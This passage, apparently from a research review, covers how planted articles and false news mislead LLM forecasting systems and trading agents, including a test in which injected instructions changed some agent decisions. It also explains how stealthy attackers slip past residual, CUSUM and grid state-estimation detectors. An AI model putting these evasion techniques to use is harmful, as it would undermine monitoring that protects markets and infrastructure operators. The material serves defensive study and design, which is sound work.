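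The second test added the article to the archive and let each system search for itself. Let e be the share of runs in which the search finds the article, f the share of opposing forecasts that reverse when it does, and b the share that reverse anyway. The total share that reverses is

ef + (1 − e)b,

so the article is responsible for e(f − b). For the best of five simple search methods on share prices, e was 15%, f was 76% and b was 20%. The formula gives a total of about 28%, of which the article accounts for only 8 percentage points.

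Systems that search more thoroughly are more exposed to planted text. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions: the AIA Forecaster, which uses ten search agents and a supervisor, and an xAI system that averages eight forecasts from the company's Grok model. The table compares them with a model that searches once.

| Questions | Single search: found article | Reversed | AIA Forecaster: found article | Reversed | Grok system: found article | Reversed |
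|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

Agents phrase their searches differently, so one usually finds the article. On share prices, the figure is 33% for both the AIA Forecaster and the single search, but Zhang and Stadie attribute most of the AIA Forecaster's 33% to the article and most of the single search's to chance.

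The archives held only 2,867 to 4,521 passages each, far fewer than the open web, which probably made the article easier to find. But Lu and Zhang's archive was much larger, and their search still retrieved 84% of the planted articles. Their models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and forecast poorly even without interference. The three models' Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, ranged from 0.18 to 0.25. Lower is better, and always answering 15% would have scored 0.127. One article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, compared with 12% by chance.

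An operator who tracks only accuracy may miss the interference. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the forecasts started to follow the attacker's chosen direction, but average accuracy hardly changed because that direction was sometimes right. Publishing two articles with opposite conclusions still produced a confident forecast, in favour of whichever article the model weighted more heavily.

### Retrieved text against trained knowledge

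According to earlier research that Zhang and Stadie summarise, a model tends to follow a page that contradicts what it learned in training if the page's text is coherent. Some models can recognise misleading evidence when asked, yet still use it in their answers.

A model's training offers little help with new events. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models 300 shares to manage and showed them old hoaxes, including the 2013 tweet. When the tweet named Obama, Google's gemini-3.5-flash sold in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", the model sold in 96% of decisions. It had apparently remembered the incident without judging the claim.

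OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna was more careful. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the tweet and a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually because the news was unconfirmed. But it always sold in response to a fake press release from 2000 that had cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

### Trading agents and false news

A trading agent is a program in which a language model reads prices and news and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. By September 2026, the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts in which such agents could trade.

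In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model, on 15 US stocks. They added a false item to the day's information and counted any change in the agent's order. False information changed 62% of decisions, while text that instead tried to give the agent new instructions changed 14%. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation, changed the order for all 15 stocks every time. Without a false item, the order did not change in 150 repeated tests.

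The 62% measures how much the agent relies on the news, and some reliance is reasonable. A shareholder may have good reason to sell if police really have arrested the company's chief executive.

Removing either the named source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to zero, although this test used one stock and only five runs per version. In contrast, Lu and Zhang found that labelling an article as coming from Reuters or from an obscure blog made no difference to forecasts. Neither relying on a named source nor ignoring it protects the system, because a fabricator can easily add a source's name.

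False market data worked best when the agent had been about to hold. A made-up panel of technical indicators changed 91% of those decisions, but only 12% when the agent had been about to buy and the real indicators in its prompt supported buying. The panel had no effect on GPT-4o, a larger model, but GPT-4o still acted on 93% of the false arrest and resignation reports. The newer GPT-5 acted on fewer of those reports but was more affected by the panel, so the overall success rate of the false information was about the same for GPT-5 (45%) as for GPT-4o (44%).

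Changing an agent's decision doesn't necessarily cost its owner money. In a replay of two months of real prices, a single false news item raised the final value of a $10,000 account by an average of $30 or $125, depending on whether the news was good or bad. Repeated false good news raised it by an average of $1,309 because prices happened to rise, but it also exposed accounts to larger temporary losses. *TradeTrap* (2025) found clearer harm in another test, which gave an agent coordinated false news but accurate prices. The agent overreacted to the invented crises and breakthroughs and performed worse than it did with genuine news.

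An attacker would profit mainly by trading first and letting many agents move the price. Wang and Saxena simulated this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, using the decisions they had measured. Each agent held 300 shares and decided every four minutes. A false report of a regulatory investigation lowered the price by 0.1% when no agents were present. With 200 agents following DeepSeek's policy, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs. With 400 agents, it fell that far in every run, whichever of the three models they followed.

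These numbers depend on a thinly traded stock and on agents that sell everything at once. In a market ten times as deep, it took about 3,000 agents to cause a crash reliably. When 400 agents made decisions at different intervals of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of runs, although with 600 agents it still crashed in 97%. The simulation has not yet been checked against a real crash of this kind.

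### The fake polls of August 2026

In August 2026 an unknown company called Median Strategies published invented election polls for Los Angeles, Wisconsin and Nevada. The Los Angeles poll gave Mayor Karen Bass a lead of about 12 points. Her campaign shared it, and news outlets reported it as real. The Washington Examiner's *Fake polling firm says it published misleading report* (2026) reports that the Wisconsin poll put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in the Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won.

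After the Los Angeles Times revealed the hoax, many people suspected an attempt to manipulate prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. Rahil Prakash, the 21-year-old behind the hoax, called it a social experiment and said he had placed no bets. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), people with knowledge of his Kalshi account said the company found no bets on those races. A Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, but this is weaker evidence because Polymarket's overseas site allows anonymous trading.

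The measured effect was small. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the price of a Bass contract on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes. Someone who bought 10,000 contracts at 63 cents and sold them all at 65 would have made $200 before fees, but selling that many would have been hard because a typical trade was under $10. On Polymarket, about 20 accounts bought thousands of contracts within minutes of the poll. The price there rose from 61 cents the day before the poll to a peak of 70 cents on 17 August, but The American Prospect found no clear sign of a large purchase followed by a sale. Other news could explain part of the rise over those days.

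Kalshi said the episode showed that its markets filter out misinformation. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls produced no visible price movement, but those posts drew little attention, so they are a weak test of that claim. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, argues that such markets are very easy to manipulate and that the consequences are especially serious in elections. The fake polls show that false figures can reach a campaign and the press within days, but provide little evidence that someone can profit from such figures.

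### Requiring independent sources

A system can refuse to act on a claim until a second source confirms it. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market with 400 agents, this rule reduced the average fall after a false headline from about 9.6% to 0.1%. When the check failed for half of the agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

The second source also has to be independent. In 2025 CNBC repeated the tariff claim on air, Reuters published it citing CNBC, and the person behind the Walter Bloomberg account answered "Reuters" when asked for a source, so a program that counted outlets would have found three. Checking a second source would have worked better in 2013, because the false message never appeared on AP's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*.

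Models that read the same feed rely on the same sources, however many models there are. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a system in which three analyst models debated before a trader model acted was misled about as often as a single model (74% versus 75%). When the analysts reported separately to a model that combined their views, the rate fell to 9%. The combined report was more cautious, so the trader usually did nothing. The test used only false reports, so it doesn't show whether the trader would also fail to act on true ones.

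Forecasters can limit the influence of any one article by making a separate forecast from each document and taking the median. In Lu and Zhang's test of this method, a single planted article had almost no effect beyond chance. Five planted articles still moved 52% of forecasts across the decision threshold, because they often outnumbered the genuine documents. Zhang and Stadie combined a similar method with a filter for suspicious articles. The combination withstood four false articles but not 16, and even without an attack it changed 29% of decisions and discarded 39% of the genuine news. It also requires control of the search index, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have.

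### Checking the source and its record

Lu and Zhang also tested a list of 2,000 approved publishers. The list removed the effect of articles from unknown sites without making ordinary forecasts worse, but planted articles regained their full effect when they carried an approved publisher's name. Such a list therefore needs proof of origin, such as a verified domain or a digital signature. Proof of origin still doesn't show that a claim is true, since the false 2013 tweet came from AP's own account.

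Asking where the information came from can still help. The New York Times and the polling site FiftyPlusOne left the Median Strategies polls out of their databases because the company would not say who ran it or answer other basic questions. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne told Peoples and colleagues that a forger who gave plausible answers might have had fake polls included.

Judging each article by its text alone works badly. Zhang and Stadie asked four models whether individual passages were fabricated, and the models flagged 98% of the false ones but also 46% of the genuine ones. If one article in 1,000 is false, a filter with those rates would discard about 460 genuine articles in every 1,000 it checks, and would almost always catch the false one.

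### Dates and delay

Operators need to record when their own system first saw a page, because publishers can put any date on it. The stories in Lu and Zhang's archive, collected in 2024 and 2025, carried dates from 1995 to 2029. A recorded date lets a system treat a page that appeared yesterday with more caution than one that people have had a year to challenge. But genuine news is also new, so this works better for questions about a company's history than for questions about this morning's events.

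Waiting helps if someone corrects the false claim in the meantime. A program that waited ten minutes would have avoided the whole 2013 price drop. In 2025, ten minutes might have been too short, because CNBC took up to about 20 minutes to correct its report, according to PolitiFact. The fake Los Angeles poll went uncorrected for several days, and a page about an invented hot-dog contest might never be corrected. A program that waits also misses part of the price change when the news is true.

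A trader can act on an unconfirmed report with only a tenth of the usual amount, which cuts both the early gain if the report is true and the loss if it is false by nine tenths. The limit has to operate outside the language model, because the model might otherwise find a reason to exceed it. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor noted in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it replaced the agents' forecast in only 10 of 300 runs, because the system allowed this only when the supervisor was highly confident.

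Automatic limits on trading can help even when nobody has identified the report as false. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, freezing the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sudden price fall reduced the average drop from 9.6% to 1.1%. The freeze also interrupted normal trading between 0.6 and 2.4 times an hour, depending on the model behind the agents. A rule that sold an agent's shares once the agent had lost 3% made the drop much worse, because each round of sales pushed more agents past the limit. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs under that rule.

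## Detecting manipulated readings

Most detectors compare each reading with a prediction and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. Engineers developed this test to find broken sensors, which don't adapt to it. A manipulator can learn how the test works and choose readings that pass.

### How the residual test works

In the earlier example, the true travel time on a road typically changes by 1 minute between readings, and a reading is typically off by 10 minutes. The test has four steps.

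1. Predict the next reading from the earlier ones. Suppose the Kalman filter's estimate is 20 minutes, so it predicts 20.
2. Subtract the prediction from the reading. If the reading is 45, the difference, called the residual, is 25.
3. Divide the residual by its expected spread. The spread here is 10.5 minutes, slightly more than the reading's own error because the prediction is also uncertain. The scaled residual is 2.4.
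4. Raise an alarm if the scaled residual is beyond a threshold, such as 3 in either direction. A reading of 45 passes.

If errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once in 370 honest readings.

When several sensors report at once, the test also has to allow for errors that usually occur together. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give the standard formula,

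D = rᵀΣ⁻¹r,

where r is the list of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each one varies and how closely they vary together. Suppose two thermometers in a room have residuals with a spread of 1 degree and a correlation of 0.9. If both read 2 degrees too high, D is 4.2. If one reads 2 degrees too high and the other 2 degrees too low, D is 80. A threshold of 11.8 would again give one false alarm in 370, so only the disagreement sets off the alarm.

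### The largest unnoticed push

On the example road, a false reading can be up to 31.5 minutes from the prediction without causing an alarm. The filter gives it a weight of 0.095, so the estimate moves by at most 3 minutes. If the true time typically changed by 10 minutes between readings, a false reading could be 49 minutes from the prediction without causing an alarm, and its weight would be 0.62, so it could move the estimate by 30 minutes. With the best filter weight, the largest shift in the estimate that one false reading can cause without an alarm equals the threshold times the typical real change between readings, so the test protects volatile quantities least.

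This limit applies to each reading separately. Someone who controls the feed can keep every reading just inside the threshold, and the prediction will rise with the estimate. Ten such readings move the estimate on the example road by 30 minutes without triggering an alarm.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, makes this harder by adding up small residuals:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + |r_k| − b).

Here r_k is the scaled residual, and b is an allowance set slightly above the average size of the residual for a genuine reading, which is about 0.8. The system raises an alarm when S passes a limit. If b is 1 and the limit is 5, readings that are each 3 spreads too high raise S to 2, 4 and then 6, so the third raises the alarm. In the long run, the manipulator can shift readings by only b spreads each without raising the alarm, which moves the estimate by 1 minute per reading instead of 3. But a single false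 reading can be 6 spreads off without raising the alarm if S starts at zero, so it makes sense to use both tests.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) tried such attacks on a room-sized water treatment plant. They assumed an attacker who knows the detector's model, test and threshold, and so never sets off an alarm. Because a detection rate is useless against this attacker, they measured how far the attacker could move the plant per unit of time and compared that with the average time between false alarms.

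In one experiment, the attacker made a tank's level reading rise more slowly than the water. The inlet valve closes when the reading reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an error of 0.3 metres is enough to spill water. With the single-reading test, preventing an overflow required a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM prevented the overflow with one false alarm every 170 minutes, or about eight a day.

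Another attack used false acidity readings to keep a pump adding acid. No detector could stop this indefinitely, but a more detailed model of the plant gave the operators more time. The attacker needed over five minutes to reach a damaging level of acidity when the detector used the most detailed of three models, and less than three minutes when it used either of the others.

### False readings that agree with each other

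Power grid operators estimate the network's state from many meters whose readings overlap, so a single broken meter usually disagrees with the rest. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) proves that an attacker can avoid this disagreement completely.

In a simplified linear model of the grid, the readings are

z = Hx + noise,

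where x is the list of unknown quantities and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on them. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large. Now suppose the attacker picks any error c and adds Hc to the readings. The best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

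The false readings are exactly what the meters would have shown if the true state had been x + c instead of x, so the alarm can't detect the change, however large c is.

The simplest case, ignoring losses, is a power line carrying 80 megawatts with a meter at each end. If the attacker adds 10 to one meter, the readings are 90 and 80, the estimate is 85, and the residuals are 5 and −5. If the attacker adds 10 to both, the estimate is 90 and the residuals are zero. Protecting one meter prevents this undetected change, because any change to the other makes the readings disagree. An independent third meter has the same effect if the attacker can't reach it.

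One protected meter is not enough when there are more unknowns. Suppose two metered lines carry 30 and 50 megawatts out of a station, and a third meter measures the total.

| Meters the attacker changes | Readings (line 1, line 2, total) | Estimates for lines 1 and 2 | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 50, 80 | 30, 50 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Line 1 | 40, 50, 80 | 36.7, 46.7 | 3.3, 3.3, −3.3 |
| Line 1 and total | 40, 50, 90 | 40, 50 | 0, 0, 0 |
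| Lines 1 and 2 | 40, 40, 80 | 40, 40 | 0, 0, 0 |

Protecting the total meter secures the sum, but the attacker can still make power appear to flow through the wrong line. Protecting line 1's meter secures the estimate for line 1 but leaves line 2 exposed. Protecting any two meters secures both estimates, because two readings determine two unknowns. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) looks for the smallest set of meters that protects chosen parts of a grid's state.

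Liu and colleagues also prove that with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct an undetectable attack. In the example, any two meters are enough. In a standard test network with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, an attacker needs over 800 meters for this guarantee, but 10 were usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen unknown.

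The attack is hard to carry out, for reasons unrelated to the residual test. The attacker must know H, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures and is normally available only in the control centre. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues add that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and that experienced operators might notice something odd.

### Attacks on Bayesian forecasts

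A Bayesian forecasting model gives a probability for each possible next reading, so an operator can check whether the readings are becoming improbable. Naveiro, in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, studies attacks on an operator who does this. For each reading, the monitor divides its probability under the current model by its probability under an alternative model. If B_t is this ratio, the monitor tracks

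V_t = B_t × min(1, V_(t−1))

and raises an alarm when V falls too low. Five readings in a row that are each half as likely under the current model would reduce V from 1 to about 0.03. Taking logarithms turns this rule into a form of CUSUM.

In Naveiro's first example, a company will buy an advertisement only if it forecasts at least 105 visitors, because the advertisement costs 100 and earns 0.95 per visitor. Without tampering, the forecast is about 80. An insider adds a few fake connections in each of the last 20 periods, which pushes the forecast above 105 without setting off the monitor.

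In the second example, a supermarket should stock 136 units of a product for the weekend, and the attacker wants it to stock no more than 116. The attacker achieves this without setting off the monitor by gradually lowering the recorded sales over the three previous weekends. An attack that used the smallest possible total change also reached 116, but it set off the monitor. Small changes are therefore not necessarily the hardest to detect. The attacker does better to make changes that the model can fit as a trend.

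This attacker knows the model, the monitor and all the data in advance, so the examples are a worst case. They show that an attack can succeed, but not how often an outsider could succeed.

A manipulator might also attack the expected spread. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) constructs attacks that change a model's uncertainty estimate as well as its prediction. If someone could raise the expected spread on the example road from 10.5 minutes to 20, the test would accept an error of 60 minutes. Their study covered regression and classification, not live feeds. The spread in a basic Kalman filter doesn't depend on the readings, so the danger is greater for systems that estimate the spread from recent data.

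An attacker may not need false values. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026), the attacker only deletes or duplicates genuine observations. In a model that shared information between counties, deleting the data for seven homes in five other counties changed the prediction for Lake County and made it look more certain. A residual test can't examine a reading that never arrives, so an operator also needs to count the readings and investigate gaps and duplicates.

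### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 reading in 10,000 is false, and a detector catches 99% of false readings but also flags 1% of genuine ones. Out of a million readings, 100 are false, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, does the same calculation for a medical test and then for computer break-ins. He assumes a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. If it catches only 70% at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are right. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few attacks.

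Requiring two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. If errors are independent, the false alarm rate in the first example falls from 1% to 0.01%, and about half of the remaining alarms are correct. But this rule misses a manipulator who needs only one false reading at noon. It also doesn't help when the cause of a false alarm persists, as a real traffic jam does.

A detector can still be useful when only 1% of its alarms are right, if checking an alarm takes little effort. A program that automatically compares a price with a second source can make 10,000 checks to catch 99 false readings, but a person can't check that many. Axelsson argues that staff soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, and cites old advice for burglars to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

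### Detectors on a real plant

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on readings from a 143-channel sodium test facility and on a widely used chemical plant simulator. He altered recorded readings but kept each sensor within its plausible range, so a simple limit alarm would not trigger. He set a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds.

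The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged. The classical detectors use standard statistics, and the others use neural networks.

| Change to the readings | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift with gaps | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Related sensors moved together | 100% | 2% | 100% | 41% |
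| Increasing noise | 100% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Old readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A neural detector that looks reliable on the simulator can be almost useless on a real plant. The classical results are much better, but they warrant some caution because there were four classical detectors and only two neural ones, and the best one can differ from row to row. An operator who ran all four to get the best result each time would also get more false alarms.

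Each detector also misses some kinds of change. One classical detector measures only how fast readings change. It did no better than chance when Blakely added a constant error to a sensor, and it rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a working one.

None of the detectors caught the replayed readings, probably because they were normal readings when the plant recorded them. Leaving aside Stuxnet-style sabotage, an attacker can replay readings without knowing H or the detector's threshold. Blakely also fixed the changes in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the detector could probably do better than the table suggests.

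### Manipulation or real change

A large residual shows that the model predicted badly, but not why. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) warns that detectors on cryptocurrency prices need careful tuning, because genuine prices also jump.

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a baseline can go out of date. For each detector, they set a threshold that flagged 1% of the normal readings used to build it, then applied that threshold to later recordings from SWaT, a water treatment plant built for security research. Four of the five detectors flagged 78% to 80% of the later normal readings, while the fifth flagged 1.3%.

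Updating the baseline is the obvious remedy, but the detector can then learn to treat an attack as normal, as in gradual poisoning. Shi and colleagues measured how often detectors rated an attacked reading as more suspicious than a normal one; guessing would score 50%. Updating raised one detector's score from 45% to 79% on a water distribution system, but lowered another's from 89% to 52% on SWaT. The researchers had paused updates when alarms were frequent to keep attacks out of the baseline, but some long attacks still entered it.

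Across 15 combinations of detector and system, the average score was 75% without updates and 76% with them. Updating only where residuals had stayed high for most of the recording raised the average to 81%. But this rule used the whole recording, which an operator doesn't have while the system is running.

Comparing a reading with those from other sensors can help reveal manipulation. A real heatwave warms every weather station in the area, whereas the 2026 spikes at Charles de Gaulle airport appeared at only one. A real traffic jam should also slow the roads that feed into it. These checks work only if the manipulator can't also manipulate the other sensors, and they don't help when the reading is accurate. A second electricity meter at the Rumford mill would have shown the same reading as the first, because the mill really was buying the power.

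### Signals that test the channel

An operator can also make a small change to the system and check that the readings respond. *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) mentions a version for power grids in which the operator changes the electrical properties of some lines. This changes H, the matrix that relates the grid's state to its readings, so an attacker who still uses the old H creates a residual.

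To detect replayed readings, an operator could turn a heater up slightly at random times and check that the thermometer follows, because an old recording won't contain today's pattern. A small temperature change takes many readings to confirm. If the extra heat raises the temperature by 0.2 degrees and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of about 1 degree, the operator needs about 450 readings with the extra heat and 450 without it for the difference to be three times its standard error. A larger increase would need fewer readings but disturb the process more.

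An attacker who adds 10 degrees to each live reading passes this test, because the readings still respond to the heater in the same way.

Operators can also disguise the readings. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes earlier work in which sensors' outputs go through a coding matrix that attackers don't know. In a simple version, the two meters on the power line multiply their readings by secret factors of 1.3 and 0.8, so a flow of 80 becomes 104 and 64. If an attacker adds 10 to both, they decode to 87.7 and 92.5, which no longer agree. But someone who watches the coded readings long enough can work out the ratio between the factors and add 13 and 8 instead. The operator therefore has to keep changing the factors.

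### What to do after an alarm

A system still has to make a decision after it raises an alarm, and a manipulator may trigger the alarm to get the fallback decision.

**Holding the old value** is safe only if the new reading is false. Suppose a lending program lends up to 80% of a token's value, and the token's price really falls from $10 to $6. If the program treats the fall as suspicious and keeps using $10, anyone can profit without falsifying anything by buying a token for $6, borrowing $8 against it and never repaying.

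**Switching to another source** lets an attacker choose which source the system uses. Grid operators often remove the meter with the largest scaled residual and recalculate the estimate. Kim and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this procedure to get unaltered meters removed. Suppose three equally accurate meters measure a flow of 80, and the attacker changes two of them to 90. The average is 86.7, so the unaltered meter has the largest residual. Once the operator removes it, the other two agree on 90. An undetectable Hc attack would have needed all three meters. Kim and colleagues find that in larger networks, their approach can need only about half as many meters as an Hc attack.

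Stopping the program when a reading looks suspicious prevents a wrong decision but also blocks right ones. A borrower whose collateral is about to be sold could send one absurd price to halt the program and gain time. Someone about to lose a bet could do the same if an alarm cancels the contract.

A filter can also reduce the weight of a surprising reading instead of rejecting it. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) discusses this approach for models that don't match reality. If the filter treats any residual above 3 spreads as exactly 3, a single absurd reading has a limited effect, and the estimate still follows a real change, though more slowly. A patient manipulator can therefore still shift the estimate gradually with repeated false readings.

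The fallback can also differ between decisions. During an alarm, a lending program could stop making new loans but still accept repayments, so that nobody can borrow against a falsely high price and honest borrowers can still reduce their debts. Forced sales are harder to handle, because waiting for confirmation before selling collateral reduces the harm from a false low price, but in a real crash the collateral loses value while the program waits.

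## Choosing an averaging rule that is costly to move

A manipulator who stays within a detector's threshold can still shift an estimate, so designers also try to make each shift expensive. They can judge an aggregation rule by the minimum cost of moving its result by a given amount. The best rule depends on what makes the readings costly to change.

### Seven prices and three kinds of cost

Suppose a benchmark combines seven prices, all at $100, and someone wants to raise it to $110. The designer can use the mean, the median or a trimmed mean, which drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest prices and averages the rest.

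The table gives the cost of the cheapest attack on each rule. In the first column, moving a price by q dollars costs q² dollars. In the second, changing each price costs $1,200, however far it moves. In the third, the manipulator pays both costs.

| Rule | Cost depends on distance | Cost depends on number of prices | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $700 | $1,200 | $4,850 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one from each end | $600 | $2,400 | $5,475 |
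| Trimmed mean, dropping two from each end | $500 | $3,600 | $5,700 |
| Median | $400 | $4,800 | $5,200 |

When the cost of changing a price depends on how far it moves, raising a single price by $70 would cost $4,900. The cheapest way to raise the mean by $10 is to raise all seven prices by $10, at $100 each, while raising the median by $10 requires only four of those changes. When every change costs the same, raising one price to $170 is enough to move the mean, but the median still requires four changes. When both costs apply, the best attack on the mean raises two prices by $35 each, and the best attack on the rule that drops the two highest and two lowest prices raises four by $15 each.

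Hernando-Veciana (2026), in *From Means to Medians*, proves the general result. The mean is best when there is no fixed cost per price and each extra dollar of distortion costs more than the last. The median is best when only the number of prices matters. When both matter and the fixed cost is large enough, a trimmed mean is best. Let k be the fixed cost per price, c(q) the cost of moving a price by q, and P the shift the manipulator wants. The designer should trim a share τ from each end:

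τ = ½ × [1 − c′(2P) / c̄(2P)], where c̄(2P) = (k + c(2P)) / 2P.

The fraction is the cost of one more dollar of distortion divided by the average cost per dollar, both at a distortion of 2P. In the example these are $40 and $80, so τ is a quarter. A quarter of seven prices is 1.75, which is consistent with the table, where dropping two is best. If the fixed cost were $400 or less, no trimmed mean would beat the ordinary mean.

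### Why no other rule does better

The proof compares symmetric rules, which return the midpoint whenever the prices are spread evenly around it. Means, medians and trimmed means all do this.

If an attacker raises all seven prices by $10, every symmetric rule returns $110. When cost depends on distance, this attack costs $700, so no symmetric rule can cost more than that to move by $10, and the mean costs exactly that much.

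For the median, suppose the manipulator raises one price to $110 and three to $120. The prices are now $100, $100, $100, $110, $120, $120 and $120, which are symmetric around $110. Every symmetric rule again returns $110, so the manipulator never needs to change more than four prices, and the median already requires four. With both kinds of cost, the same attack costs $6,100, which is therefore the most that any symmetric rule can make the manipulation cost. The best rule in the table, at $5,700, is close to that limit.

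The trimmed-mean result assumes that all honest prices are equal, which is roughly true where traders quickly remove price differences. The proof also ranks rules only by how hard they are to manipulate, not by how accurate they are on honest data.

Hernando-Veciana uses the result to explain why traditional benchmarks are usually means and blockchain oracles usually medians. On a blockchain, changing each price takes at least one transaction, and the manipulator may have to pay a lot for that transaction's place in the queue, while flash loans can make large distortions cheap. But the pattern is less clear than this suggests. Hernando-Veciana lists London's 4pm currency fix as a mean, while *Fixing the Fix?* (Evans, O'Neill and colleagues, 2018), a study published by Britain's financial regulator, describes it as the midpoint of two medians.

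### Large distortions in trading pools

The cost of distance does not always keep accelerating. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, study oracles that read prices from blockchain trading pools. In the usual design, the pool sets its price so that every trade leaves the product of its two holdings unchanged. Multiplying the price by r then costs the manipulator

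y(√r + 1/√r − 2),

where y is the pool's holding of the currency in which it quotes the price. Each further increase costs more than the last until the price has tripled, and less after that. A manipulator who wants a small distortion in the mean should therefore spread it over all the pools, while one who wants a huge distortion should put nearly all of it into one.

The table applies the formula to five pools that each hold $1 million.

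| Distortion | Cost of moving the mean | Cost of moving the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11,400 | $6,800 |
| 100-fold | $20.3 million | $24.3 million |

These figures assume that nobody trades between the pools during the attack. If other traders equalise the prices at once, the manipulator has to move all five pools, which costs $11,400 for the small distortion and $40.5 million for the large one under either rule. The total money in the pools then matters more than the formula that combines their prices.

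### Why small trades should count for little

Many benchmarks are calculated from trades of different sizes. Someone who buys at $1 above the market price loses $1 per unit, so a one-unit trade at that price costs them $1 and a 1,000-unit trade costs $1,000. If both trades have the same weight, the $1 loss moves the benchmark as much as the $1,000 loss. Oil traders reportedly sold small amounts at a loss to lower a published price, then bought shiploads at that price.

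Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, derive the best weights. Let R be a trader's gain when the benchmark rises by a dollar, f(s) the weight on a trade of size s, and γs the cost of distorting that trade by a dollar. The trader manipulates if some size satisfies

R f(s) > γs.

To deter a trader with stake R, the weight on a trade of size s can therefore be at most γs/R, which is close to zero for small trades. The best weight rises in proportion to size at first and then levels off. If it kept rising, the traders with the most to gain would make very large trades and dominate the benchmark.

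A weight that levels off gives traders a reason to split their orders. If it stops rising at 100 units, a trader with 200 units can double their influence by making two trades of 100. Duffie and Dworczak prove that if the administrator can't detect or prevent order splitting, the best rule of this kind is the volume-weighted average price. It weights each trade in proportion to its size, so splitting a trade doesn't change its total weight.

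They compare the rules in a numerical example with ten traders:

| Weights | Chance that a trader manipulates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights if traders can't split orders | 28% | 0.142 |
| Proportional to size, up to a cap | 24% | 0.149 |
| Proportional to size, with no cap | 7% | 0.19 |

Volume weighting has the fewest manipulators but the largest error. It makes little use of small honest trades, and the remaining manipulators all make the largest trade they can.

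### Why the most accurate benchmark tolerates some manipulation

In a simpler example, also with ten traders, the administrator can deter everyone from manipulating by making weights strictly proportional to trade size, which gives an average squared error of 0.167. A rule that lets one trader in five manipulate lowers the error to about 0.16, because it makes better use of honest trades. If nobody had a reason to manipulate, equal weights would lower it to 0.10.

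Tolerating manipulation reduces the error by only about 4% here. An administrator who also cares about public trust could reasonably choose the stricter rule.

Often no averaging rule can deter all manipulation. Doing so is possible only if the largest stake is no more than γ times the number of trades times their average size. LIBOR, an interest rate that banks used as a benchmark, was far from meeting this condition. Contracts worth an estimated $200 trillion depended on it, while the market in the underlying loans between banks was tiny.

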